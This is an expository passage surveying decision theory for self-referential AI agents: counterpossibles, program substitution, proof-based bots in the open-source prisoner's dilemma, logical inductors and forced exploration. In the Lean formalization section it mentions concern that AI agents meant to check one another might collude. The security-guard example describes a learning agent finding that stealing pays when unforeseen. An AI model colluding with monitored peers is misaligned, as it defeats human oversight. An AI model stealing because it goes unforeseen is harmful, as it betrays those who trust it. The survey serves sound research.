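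Other philosophers think that some counterpossibles are false. Daniel Nolan's well-known 1997 example concerns Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and it seems false that they would have. Soares and Fallenstein give an example from computer science, the claim that much of the internet's encryption would fail if P = NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve). They note that this claim would still seem right after somebody had proved that P and NP differ.

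The usual way to make some counterpossibles false is to add impossible worlds, in which contradictions or mathematical falsehoods hold, and to evaluate each counterpossible at the closest worlds where its antecedent is true. In Newcomb's problem, there are impossible worlds where the agent's function returns "one box" and the predictor's copy agrees, and others where the copy disagrees. Functional decision theory needs the worlds where the copy agrees to be closer. Impossible worlds give the theory's counterfactuals truth conditions, but a ranking of these worlds has to contain the same information as the missing arrows of logical dependence.

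Logics that tolerate contradictions solve a different part of the problem. In such a logic, an agent can suppose that its program returns 1 when the code makes it return 2, without the contradiction letting it prove that it receives a billion dollars. But if both statements remain in the imagined world, the predictor's rule makes the box both full and empty, so the agent still has to decide which statement to give up. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when a program returns something it can't return, and how the failure affects other statements, though they aren't sure these questions are meaningful.

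### Kocurek on agents that know their own code

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), the philosopher Alexander Kocurek thinks the problem affects fewer agents than people suppose and can be solved for the rest. He favors causal decision theory but accepts functional decision theory's verdicts for the sake of argument.

His first point depends on an ambiguity. There are eight planets, but "the number of planets could have been nine" is true if "the number of planets" means whatever number there would have been (the *de dicto* reading). It is false if the phrase means the number eight, which could not have been nine (the *de re* reading). "If my decision algorithm returned 'one box'" has the same two readings. On the *de re* reading, it is about the particular function the agent uses, which couldn't have returned anything other than what it does.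 On the *de dicto* reading, it is about whatever algorithm the agent would have had, and nothing impossible follows because agents could have had different algorithms.

Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading is enough to produce the verdicts the theory's supporters want, including taking one box in Newcomb's problem. It also suits people better, because hardly anyone knows which function describes their decisions, and their calculations should reflect that uncertainty.

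The two readings come together for an agent that satisfies a condition he calls Counterfactual Robustness. Let δ be the function that the agent actually uses, and let "||" mean "on the supposition that". The condition is:

P(my algorithm is δ || my algorithm returns a) = P(my algorithm is δ || δ returns a) = 1

Such an agent is certain that it would still be using δ even if δ's output were different. People seldom meet this condition. Kocurek imagines someone who discovers her algorithm through years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of a theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. Artificial agents with access to their source code are more likely to meet the condition, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory for such agents.

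Kocurek notes that the condition conflicts with Nolan's principle that every possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. An agent that accepts this principle and supposes that its output is different should first consider possible worlds where it runs a different algorithm. It could do this even if it had read every line of its code, just as someone who knows that there are eight planets can suppose that there were nine. So knowing its own code doesn't seem to be enough to force an artificial agent to suppose something impossible.

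The *de dicto* reading has difficulty with when the algorithm changes. On Lewis's account of closeness, the closest worlds match ours until shortly before the choice. By then the predictor has scanned the old algorithm and filled the boxes, so a last-minute change of algorithm earns only the extra $1,000. To expect the million, the agent must suppose that its algorithm was already different when the predictor examined it. Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar variant of their theory for this kind of reason. An agent that imagines using another function must also imagine that everyone who predicts the old function forecasts the new one's choice.

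For agents that do need counterpossibles, Kocurek answers an objection from Schwarz about probability. Someone who supposes that A is both true and not true seems to give A and "not A" probability 1 each, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the objection confuses two meanings of "not". Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept every sentence of the form "A or not A". A theorist can report an intuitionist's beliefs with the intuitionist's "not" and state the laws of probability with the ordinary one. In the same way, an agent can be certain of "A and not A" in its own sense of "not" while the theorist's "A and not A" has probability 0.

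Kocurek uses the same idea to explain how anyone could know which counterpossibles are true. On the view he developed with Ethan Jerzak, to suppose something impossible is to suppose that some of our words mean something else. For example, "if 1 were prime, 6 would have more than one prime factorization" is true because, if we read "prime" so that it includes 1, 6 factors into primes as both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3. Kocurek and Jerzak showed that, for a simple language of counterfactuals, this approach yields the same logic as impossible worlds.

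Kocurek says that this is not a complete theory, because words have countless possible reinterpretations and the context has to determine which are reasonable. In Newcomb's problem, two coherent reinterpretations give different answers. If the agent reinterprets "A" in both the prediction and the choice as a program that returns "one box", the opaque box is full, which is the functional answer. If it reinterprets "A" only in the choice, the box is empty, which is the causal answer.

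Kocurek doubts that one graph or ranking of worlds works in every case. He suggests that designers might tailor them to particular applications, or artificial agents might use standard machine learning to learn which ones bring the most utility in typical situations. He would still be more satisfied with an account of how an agent should judge the probability of a counterpossible.

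## Replacing the agent's program with one that returns the action

An agent could evaluate taking the ten by asking what would happen if a program that takes the ten replaced its own. This method, program substitution, supposes nothing impossible, because even if the agent's own program takes the five and so can't take the ten, a different program can. It works if the agent can find its own program in the world, and if the world responds to the new program as it would to the agent.

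### Running the world with "return A6"

Wei Dai answered Drescher's example this way in 2009. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced UDT, Dai had described an agent that looks through a world program for the places that call it. For Drescher's example, the world program is short:

```
U():
    action := A("the value of action Ai is i")
    return value(action)
```

To evaluate A6, the agent replaces A with the program "return A6" and runs U, which returns 6. It does the same with "return A7" and gets 7, so it takes A7.

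Drescher's inference doesn't arise, because the program "return A6" makes no comparisons and its choice implies nothing about what A6 is worth. Dai added that his answer assumes the "mathematical intuition" module works by substitution. His theory relies on this module for predictions but doesn't specify how it works.

The method also handles Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent's own code, because the agent replaces A in both the prediction and the choice. It therefore expects to get the million only when the replacement is "return one box".

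Yudkowsky agreed that an agent would need no causal graph if it had the rest of reality as a program with a gap where the agent goes. But he doubted that a real machine leaves such a neat gap. A computer's transistors exert a tiny gravitational pull on their surroundings, and this pull depends on values that the computer hasn't calculated yet. The computer therefore affects the world through more than its final output, and "return A6" doesn't specify those other effects.

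### An operator for the two bills

A LessWrong user later wrote the idea out as an operator called CounterfactuallyDoing and applied it to the five-and-ten problem. In slightly simplified form:

```
CounterfactuallyDoing(program, situation, choice):
    new(self, s):
        if s = situation:  return choice
        else:              return program(new, s)
    return new

U(program):
    if program(program, bills) = 10:  return 10
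    if program(program, bills) = 5:   return 5

A(self, bills):
    search for proofs of
        "U(CounterfactuallyDoing(self, bills, 5)) = x and
         U(CounterfactuallyDoing(self, bills, 10)) = y"
        for x and y in {0, 5, 10}
    if a proof with x > y turns up:  return 5
    else:                            return 10
```

The main change is that U now takes a program as its input. The agent evaluates the five as follows:

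1. The operator builds a new program from A, the situation "bills" and the choice 5.
2. U runs the new program on the bills. The situation matches, so the program returns 5 without running any of A's code.
3. U's first test fails and its second succeeds, so U returns 5, and x = 5.

The same steps with 10 give y = 10. There is no proof with x > y, so A takes the ten.

The new sentences have no "if" part that could be false, unlike the conditionals that misled the earlier agent. They state what U returns when it runs two very simple programs, and PA can prove or disprove them in a few lines. Suppose PA proved that the program returning 10 gets 0. A would then take the five, but the program returning 10 would still get 10, because it does not depend on A's search. A proof of the false sentence would not make it true, so the argument from Löb's theorem does not apply.

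The operator's "else" line matters when the agent makes several choices. The LessWrong user describes a game in which the player chooses 5 or 10 twice and wins the chosen amount only if the choices match. When the agent imagines choosing 10 first, the new program returns 10 for the first choice and runs A for the second. Because A receives the new program as "self", it takes the imagined first choice into account and picks 10 again. Similarly, if the agent imagines choosing 5 first, A picks 5 again. The agent compares 10 with 5 and chooses 10 both times.

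One reader agreed that the operator works here but called it causal decision theory under another name, since it fixes the agent's choice by hand, as surgery does. The reader expected it to fail on the problems people had designed proof-searching agents to solve, such as that of the absent-minded driver, who faces the same choice twice and can't tell which time it is. The operator's inventor replied that the aim was only to get very easy decisions right.

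The objection is correct for some ways of writing U. If Newcomb's predictor runs the program that U receives as input, substitution changes both the prediction and the choice, and the agent takes one box. If the programmer writes a separate copy of A into the predictor, substitution changes only the choice, and the agent takes both boxes. The operator is the same in each case, so the programmer settles the dispute between the two theories by deciding where U uses its input.

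### Partners that read the program

A predictor that runs the agent's program uses only its output, but a partner that reads the program may also respond to how it reaches that output. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that read each other's code before they choose. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1.

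Their program FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with programs that cooperate back. When two FairBots meet, each seems to wait for a proof about the other. Let P be "the first FairBot cooperates" and Q be "the second FairBot cooperates":

1. If PA proves P, then Q is true (from the second program's code).
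2. If PA proves Q, then P is true (from the first program's code).
3. Suppose that PA proves "P and Q". Then it proves each of them.
4. So P and Q are both true (from 1 and 2).
5. PA can carry out lines 1 to 4, so it proves "if 'P and Q' is provable, then P and Q".
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "P and Q".

Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Slepnev found this result first. The same theorem explains why an agent took the five-dollar bill, and in both cases the outcome depends on what the program looks for. FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation and defects only if it finds none, so there is no matching argument for mutual defection. The two FairBots don't need to share any code and, within limits, can use different formal systems.

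FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second proof uses a stronger logic, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot.

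An agent that uses substitution evaluates cooperating by putting CooperateBot in its place, and defecting by putting DefectBot there:

| Opponent | Payoff to CooperateBot | Payoff to DefectBot | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | Defects |
| DefectBot | −1 | 0 | Defects |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | −1 | 0 | Defects |

The agent fails in the last row. PrudentBot defects against a program that cooperates unconditionally, so the agent expects to lose 1 by cooperating. It therefore defects, PrudentBot defects too, and the agent gets 0, whereas a FairBot would have got 2.

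The inventor of CounterfactuallyDoing anticipated this, explaining that the method deliberately ignores the difference between reliably making a choice and having committed to it beforehand, and that an agent whose opponent has already read its code isn't really making a live decision. That describes the agent's position reasonably well, but the agent still loses the 2.

Barasz and colleagues use a joke about the common cold to defend PrudentBot against anyone who would instead blame it for being fussy. Someone with a cold could stay at home, and the virus could mutate into something worse, though it almost never does. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays as CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to reward it by going out and infecting friends. Many things in the world can be described as CooperateBots, so a sensible program should be able to defect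 against them.

### Checking the games by machine

Proofs about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, and in 2026 two projects checked such proofs in the proof assistant Lean. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* covers nine programs, and its automated pipeline reproved 40 of the 45 theorems about how pairs of them play. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that search only for proofs of up to k symbols. They worry that AI agents meant to check one another might collude instead.

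They prove that DupocBot, the limited version of FairBot, cooperates with itself and with CooperateBot whenever k is large enough. Another of their programs, EBot, shows what can happen to an agent that uses substitution. EBot cooperates with an opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, which is when substitution recommends cooperating. (EBot has a further clause that makes no difference against DupocBot.)

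EBot cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that EBot cooperates. EBot cooperates partly because DupocBot, when it faces DefectBot, searches for a proof of cooperation and finds none. So DupocBot's proof must show that this search through all proofs of up to k symbols fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof can fit into k symbols. If it can, both programs get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and EBot loses 1.

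The agent's estimate can therefore be wrong even for the action it takes. Substitution correctly predicts that CooperateBot would get 2 from DupocBot, but EBot may get −1 for the same action because its reasons for cooperating are harder to prove. By contrast, the older proof-searching agents could be wrong about every action except the one they took.

Duclaux and colleagues show that whether the limited version of PrudentBot cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on the same question about proof length. The original PrudentBot can move to a stronger logic to prove that a search fails, but for a program with a fixed limit, the only option is a larger limit. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) lists a related open problem, which is how long the shortest proof of P must be, given a proof of "if P is provable, then P" with k symbols. An answer would help determine how large k has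 to be before two limited FairBots cooperate.

### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argues that the agent doesn't need logical counterfactuals. She imagines a robot that reads its own source code, takes action X, and later confirms by simulation that this code returns X. The robot still feels that it could have taken Y. If it asks what would have happened if it had, it seems to be asking about a world where the same code returns Y.

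Her first alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can choose using material conditionals such as "if I take Y, I get 10". Once it knows that it took X, the conditionals about Y are no longer useful.

A drawback, according to Taylor, is that an observer with more computing power may already know what the robot will do, so the observer can't use the same conditionals to judge whether it chose well. The robot may also work out its action too early, which brings back the spurious proofs.

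A further cost appears in a problem called counterfactual mugging, which Dai's post writes as a program. The agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for the $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The two rules are worth:

- pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
- refuse on heads: $100

Dai's agent picks the better rule and pays the $100. An agent that has seen heads and considers only the consequences from that point on keeps its money. According to Taylor, denying counterfactuals most naturally leads to the second kind of agent, which, before seeing heads, would have wanted to be the kind that pays.

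Taylor came to prefer her second alternative, in which the robot's source code depends on its policy (its full rule for turning observations into actions). If the robot had taken Y, it would have had a different policy and therefore different code, so it would not have read the code it did. On this view, the robot's mistake was to imagine taking a different action while still assuming it had read the same code.

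Replacing the program removes the impossible world, much as Kocurek's reading of "my algorithm" does. It also blocks the spurious proof about the ten-dollar bill. The agent may prove that its code returns 5, but in the world where it takes the ten it has different code, so the proof implies nothing about what it would get by taking the ten. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. But the replacement also makes what the robot sees now depend on what it would do later, so such problems are harder to analyze.

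### Which program goes in

If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been different, but many programs return Y. Taylor accepts that her theory doesn't determine which of them the robot would have had. She thinks this often makes no difference.

Demski worried that it could matter a great deal. Suppose a robot has learned over many rounds that going left pays 10. To evaluate going right, it looks for the most plausible world in which its program would go right despite all that experience. Such a program might contain an odd exception, such as "go right if you have done so in less than a tenth of the rounds". The worlds where people write such programs may be odd in other ways too. If one in ten of them pays far more than the real world, the robot might go right in the hope of being in one. Demski roughly estimated that the robot might never learn to go left more than about 90 percent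 of the time, though he admitted he was being imprecise about how it would reason.

Taylor replied that the usual approach requires imagining something even stranger. If a program that maximizes some quantity goes left, it is hard to imagine that going right maximizes the same quantity, and much easier to imagine that the program was maximizing something else or wasn't a maximizer. That seems true, but Demski's objection doesn't depend on which world is stranger. His robot attributes to the action whatever usually accompanies an unusual program, just as the cosmic-ray agent counted the cost of repairs against taking the ten-dollar bill. Taylor herself compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion.

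Another participant suggested the smallest possible edit, which changes the robot's program only so that it returns Y in this one situation. CounterfactuallyDoing makes this edit. It doesn't change the payoffs, so going right is worth the same as in the real world. The imagined history may then be inconsistent, because the programmers wrote one program and the robot runs another. Taylor would also change the programmers, and then whatever led them to write different code, going back to different physical laws or initial conditions if necessary. Cutting the link between the programmers and the code avoids these further changes, but it is still surgery, on the program instead of its output.

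The small edit also helps with PrudentBot. Suppose the agent counts each opponent as a separate situation. To evaluate cooperating, it imagines a program that cooperates with PrudentBot and otherwise runs the agent's usual code. This program defects against DefectBot because the usual code does, so it passes both of PrudentBot's tests as long as PrudentBot can prove that the usual code defects there. The agent expects 2 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates. But PrudentBot will read the agent's real program and must still prove that this program cooperates.

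No replacement is safe in every world. A world program could give zero utility to any program with an exception written into it, and an agent that imagined its actions by adding such exceptions would undervalue all of them. In Troll Bridge, "return cross" gets across safely if the troll checks only whether PA is consistent, but not if the troll inspects the program for a good reason to cross, because it contains none. Taylor concedes that many ways of altering the code are "stupid" and that a troll could punish them.

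Other approaches besides substitution can be punished this way too. Barasz and colleagues point out that no program does best against every opponent, since for any program, an opponent can cooperate with everyone except it. They describe a TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they do expect to meet programs like FairBot and PrudentBot, whose behavior depends on predicting others. An agent can reasonably ignore opponents like TrollBot and still want to do well against ones like FairBot and PrudentBot.

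### Finding the copies

The agent also has to know which parts of the world to replace. Dai's post distinguishes a world program that calls the agent's program from one that calls a different program with the same outputs. Dai wanted the agent's choice to count in both cases, but replacing the agent's code by name changes only the first.

Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs a translation of A into another programming language, and the agent replaces only A. The contents of the opaque box then stay the same whichever action the agent imagines, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, and the agent takes both. Because the translation returns the same answer, the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

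One might therefore let the agent rewrite the world program into any equivalent form before it makes the replacement, so that hidden copies can come to light. A LessWrong discussion of a similar proposal showed why this goes too far. Suppose that A returns 5, and that B is an unrelated program that returns 7. Then B is equivalent to this program:

```
C():
    if A() = 5:  return 7
    else:        return 42
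```

If we replace A with "return 10", C returns 42. We could have written any other number in the last line, so the agent can "show" that taking the ten would make B return any number. The method therefore still produces spurious counterfactuals, which it was meant to avoid.

The participant who raised this problem suggested a stricter rule, which replaces only those parts of the world program that provably do the same as A. The program B contains no such part, so the rule leaves it unchanged. But if A takes no input and provably returns 5, then a parking meter that always displays 5 also does the same as A. The rule works better for programs that take many inputs, since two of them are unlikely to agree on every input by accident. It would still miss partial copies, such as Dai's examples of a program that returns only the first part of the agent's output and one that agrees with the agent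 on only some inputs.

All this assumes that the world is a program with recognizable parts. Another participant asked what would count as a part if the world were the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and agents ran on computers built out of the cells. The proposal's defender had no answer, but pointed out that functional decision theory also requires finding the agent in the grid.

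## Agents that learn from trying actions at random

An agent that can't find its own program in the world can still learn what an action leads to by taking it. But if it never takes the ten-dollar bill, it never learns what the bill is worth. The obvious remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random. This works for the choice between the two bills, but it can mislead the agent when an action has different consequences if taken at random than if taken habitually.

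### A market in mathematical claims

A deterministic agent that is unsure what it will do must assign probabilities to facts it could in principle calculate. Standard Bayesian models can't represent this uncertainty, because the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of every digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces these rules with a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence, so 10 cents means 10 percent. Traders, which are programs, buy and sell the shares while a theorem prover slowly establishes which sentences are true.

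A logical inductor is a sequence of prices against which no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for digits too late for anyone to calculate in time. A trader could sell one share for each digit, collect 30 cents, and pay out $1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 20 cents per share. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents. In the same way, they come to reflect any pattern that an efficient program can find, often long before the theorem prover reaches the relevant sentences.

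Garrabrant and colleagues show that an ordinary program can compute such prices. For any trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The program combines more and more traders into one, and each day it sets prices at which the combined trader would not trade. The program is far too slow to use, and it only forms beliefs, so an agent needs another rule for acting on them.

### Bets that nobody settles

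The natural rule is to compare conditional prices. To find the probability of getting ten dollars given that it takes the ten, the agent divides the price of "I take the ten and get ten dollars" by the price of "I take the ten". Suppose these prices are 20 cents and 40 cents, so the conditional price is 0.5. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of the first sentence and sell half a share of the second. The purchase costs 20 cents and the sale brings in 20 cents, so the bet is free to enter. It then pays:

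- agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars: 1 − 0.5 = 50 cents gained
- agent takes the ten and gets something else: 50 cents lost
- agent takes the five: nothing, because both shares are worthless

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that faces the two bills in round after round. It takes the five if the market's expected payoff is higher given the five than given the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. He shows that with some logical inductors, this agent settles on the five. In his construction, one trader starts with most of the market's wealth:

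1. The rich trader bets that the agent will get five dollars if it takes the five, and nothing if it takes the ten.
2. No other trader has enough money to move these prices much, so the market's expected payoffs are about 5 and 0.
3. The agent takes the five and gets five dollars.
4. The bets about the five settle. They were accurate, so the rich trader loses nothing.
5. The bets about the ten lapse, because the agent did not take it.
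6. The rich trader starts the next round with as much money as before and does the same again.

A poorer trader may value the ten correctly and bet on it every time, but its bets lapse too, so it never becomes rich enough to correct the price. The market still meets the definition of a logical inductor, since no trader can profit from a mispriced bet that never settles. The ten can keep looking bad here just because the agent never takes it, whereas spurious proofs needed Löb's theorem to make it look bad.

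In the discussion of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a reader asked whether a single dominant trader was a fair test, and suggested adding traders who would keep the market's probability of each action above some minimum. Eisenstat answered that it wouldn't be enough for the market to expect the agent to take the ten sometimes, because the dominant trader loses money only if the agent actually takes it. He conceded that the case of the two bills has an easier solution. If the market priced every sentence at $1 as soon as it was proved and respected elementary logic, the short proof that the ten pays ten dollars would set the price. The problem remains when payoffs are too hard to prove and the agent has to generalize from experience.

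### Accidents and experiments

Occasional malfunctions would settle some bets about actions an agent otherwise never takes, but they are no substitute for experiments. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the cosmic-ray example, the agent nearly always takes the left path and goes right only when damaged, so bets about going right would settle only when it is damaged.

We can borrow payoffs from a similar case in Yudkowsky and Soares. The left path is worth $1, the right path is worth $100, and a damaged agent needs a $1,000 check-up. Going right is then worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so the agent goes left.

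Forced exploration makes the agent take every action with some small probability, usually written ε (epsilon). Suppose that a fault sends this agent right once in a million decisions, and that it also goes right at random once in a hundred. Only about one right turn in 10,000 then comes from a fault, so the right path is worth about:

100 − 0.0001 × 1,000 = $99.90

The agent now prefers the right path. If it explored only as often as it malfunctioned, half of its right turns would come from malfunctions, and the right path would still look like a loss of $400. With these payoffs, it has to explore a little over nine times as often as it malfunctions before the right path looks better than the left.

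Exploration also defeats the rich trader. In Garrabrant's version, the agent first checks the market's probability for each action. If one is below ε, the agent takes that action, much as the chicken rule makes an agent take any action its logic rules out. Suppose the rich trader has sold 1,000 contracts at a cent each. Each contract pays $1 if the agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars, and is void if the agent takes the five. The next time the agent tries the ten, the trader loses $990. The trader can't sustain such losses for long, so the agent learns to take the ten in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. If ε is 1 percent, the agent averages about $9.95 a round (0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5).

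Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to foresee its experiments. If it could tell that it wasn't about to explore, it could treat ordinary rounds as a separate kind of situation, and what it had learned by exploring might not carry over to them. Checking for actions that seem too unlikely is a good way to prevent this, because the agent then acts differently whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

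An agent that explores at random sometimes does things it has good reason to avoid. If it makes 10,000 decisions beside a cliff and explores in 0.1 percent of them, it can expect to walk over the edge about ten times, provided it survives each fall. One critic of forced exploration called it a hack, arguing that a good theory should rely on the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking. Someone replied that nearly every algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown odds explores. The critic answered that it makes sense for those algorithms to explore because they gather information for later rounds, but that a single decision shouldn't need random acts just to make its alternatives well defined. That seems right, though an agent that learns from experience also needs the information.

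### The trembling hand

Economists met a similar problem in game theory. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the firm already there threatens a price war:

| | Newcomer's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Newcomer enters, incumbent shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| Newcomer enters, incumbent starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

If the newcomer believes the threat, it stays out. The incumbent then never has to fight the price war, so planning one costs it nothing, and the threat survives for the same reason as the rich trader's bets. Neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, even though a price war would be a foolish response to an actual entry.

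In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed testing such plans by supposing that each possible move has a small probability of happening by mistake, as if the player's hand trembled. If the newcomer enters by mistake 1 percent of the time, planning a price war is worth 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 to the incumbent, and planning to share is worth 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 2 = 4.97. The incumbent prefers to share, so the newcomer enters. Selten kept only the plans that remain best as the probability of a mistake shrinks toward zero.

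COEDT, a variant of evidential decision theory, applies this idea to the two bills without making the agent explore. It allows only beliefs that are limits of sensible beliefs in which both actions have some probability. If the agent has any chance of taking the ten, however small, the expected payoff given the ten is exactly ten dollars, so it is also ten dollars in the limit. COEDT therefore rules out the belief that the agent always takes the five, combined with a low estimate for the ten, and the agent takes the ten.

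The method can fail when two agents act in turn. Suppose the first agent can either end the game, leaving both with nothing, or let the second choose whether both receive ½ or 1. The second may choose ½ because, in the imagined worlds where mistakes happen, the first is more likely to end the game if the second would choose 1. This threat is irrational and has probability zero in the limit, but it still changes the second agent's choice. Selten avoided this problem by making the players' mistakes independent of each other.

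Whether to treat an unexpected move as an independent mistake is the subject of a long debate about backward induction, the method of solving a game by starting from its last move. Consider a game in which Ann moves first, then Bob, then Ann again, and each can stop the game or pass:

| Who stops the game | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, at her first turn | 2 | 0 |
| Bob | 1 | 3 |
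| Ann, at her second turn | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody | 3 | 5 |

At her second turn, Ann would stop and get 4 instead of 3. Bob would expect this, so he would stop and get 3 instead of 2. Ann therefore stops at her first turn and gets 2.

But suppose Ann passes. If Bob thinks her hand slipped, he should still expect her to stop next time, so he stops. If he takes the pass as a sign that Ann doesn't reason as the argument assumes, he may expect her to pass again. Let *q* be the probability that she passes again. Passing is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) to Bob, which is more than 3 if *q* is above one third. In that case he passes, and Ann can get 4 by stopping at her second turn, so a perfectly rational Ann might pass at her first turn to look irrational.

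The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden argued in 1989 that players can't assume their shared belief in each other's rationality would survive a move that rational players never make. Robert Aumann in effect replied in 1995 by proving that common knowledge of rationality does lead to the backward-induction result in games of this kind. Critics accept the proof but question its assumptions about what players would think after such a move. The agent on the left path has the same difficulty when it imagines going right. If going right is a sign of damage, the agent should expect a $1,000 bill, and if it is a harmless slip, the agent should expect $100. Forced exploration resolves this by making most of the agent's unusual actions slips.

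### When a random act is not like a habitual one

An agent that treats an act as a slip gets the wrong answer when other people respond to its habits. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and won't hire anyone who would steal. But she may not foresee a random theft, or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing.

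Suppose the job pays $500 a week and a theft brings in another $200. An agent that is honest except when it explores gets $500 in ordinary weeks and $700 when it steals at random, so it learns that stealing is worth $200 more than honesty. If it makes stealing its policy, the interviewer sees this in its code and the agent gets nothing. The agent measured the payoff from stealing accurately, but only for thefts that nobody expected.

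Garrabrant gives a version with the two bills in which the predictor is the agent's own market. The agent receives the bill it takes, plus $100 times the market's probability that it takes the five. With exploration in 1 percent of rounds, its payoffs are:

| What the agent usually does | Payoff for the five | Payoff for the ten |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 5 + 99 = $104 | 10 + 99 = $109 |
| Takes the ten | 5 + 1 = $6 | 10 + 1 = $11 |

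Trying the other bill doesn't change the bonus, whatever the agent's habit, because the market can't distinguish experiments from other rounds. The ten therefore always looks five dollars better, so the agent learns to take it nearly every time. It gets $11, but would have gotten $104 if it had habitually taken the five.

The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to predict the agent and copy its move. Suppose both begin by cooperating. The opponent doesn't foresee the agent's random defections, so the agent does better when it defects and starts to defect more often. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too. Throughout, the agent finds no connection between its random moves and what the opponent does.

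A causal decision theorist might say that the agent has learned the truth, since taking the ten earns five dollars more once the market has set its probability. This is also the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Exploration gives the argument experimental support, but doesn't show that the agent has the better policy.

### A fact the agent already knows

Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee every experiment. In his example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit. A far more powerful predictor does not, but it can work out exactly what the agent would do in either case. The agent receives the bill it takes, and if the bit is 1, it gets another $100 if it *would* have taken the five had the bit been 0. Two policies are worth comparing:

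- take the ten whatever the bit is: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = $10
- take the five on 0 and the ten on 1: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 110 = $57.50

The agent learns the worse policy. When the bit is 0, there is no bonus, so the agent takes the ten. When the bit is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done if the bit had been 0, so it takes the ten again. Exploration only confirms that taking the ten gives more in both cases.

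This has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, and Garrabrant thinks it comes up all the time, for example whenever people keep secrets. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability *p* that it is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars, and Bob does best by being honest. Alice loses nothing by showing a low card. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she has a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses only 25 cents.

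Updateless decision theory handles both games because it selects the policy that looks best before anyone sees the bit or the card. A Bayesian agent can always evaluate policies this way using its prior, which gives probabilities for everything it might learn. An agent that uses a logical inductor has no suitable equivalent, because the inductor's early prices come from a market that has done very little computation. Garrabrant knew of no way to combine those prices with updateless choice. He regards this as a serious defect because an agent that foresaw the game before learning the bit would want to rewrite itself to follow another theory.

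### Forgetting whether it is exploring

One later proposal tries to identify good counterfactuals with a test. The agent reports the payoff it expects from each action, and the test environment takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability ε it takes a random action. The agent starts with accurate statistics about how it behaves in the test. It then receives an observation that is useful but also reveals whether the environment is about to act at random. A good agent earns a high payoff and accurately estimates the payoff of the action that the environment takes.

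Suppose an agent must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and its observation encodes both the weather forecast and whether there will be an override. An agent that ignores the observation can estimate the payoff of both actions from its statistics, but it also ignores the forecast. An agent that uses the whole observation may know that it will rain and that there will be no override. It is then certain to carry the umbrella, so the expected payoff for leaving it at home is 0/0.

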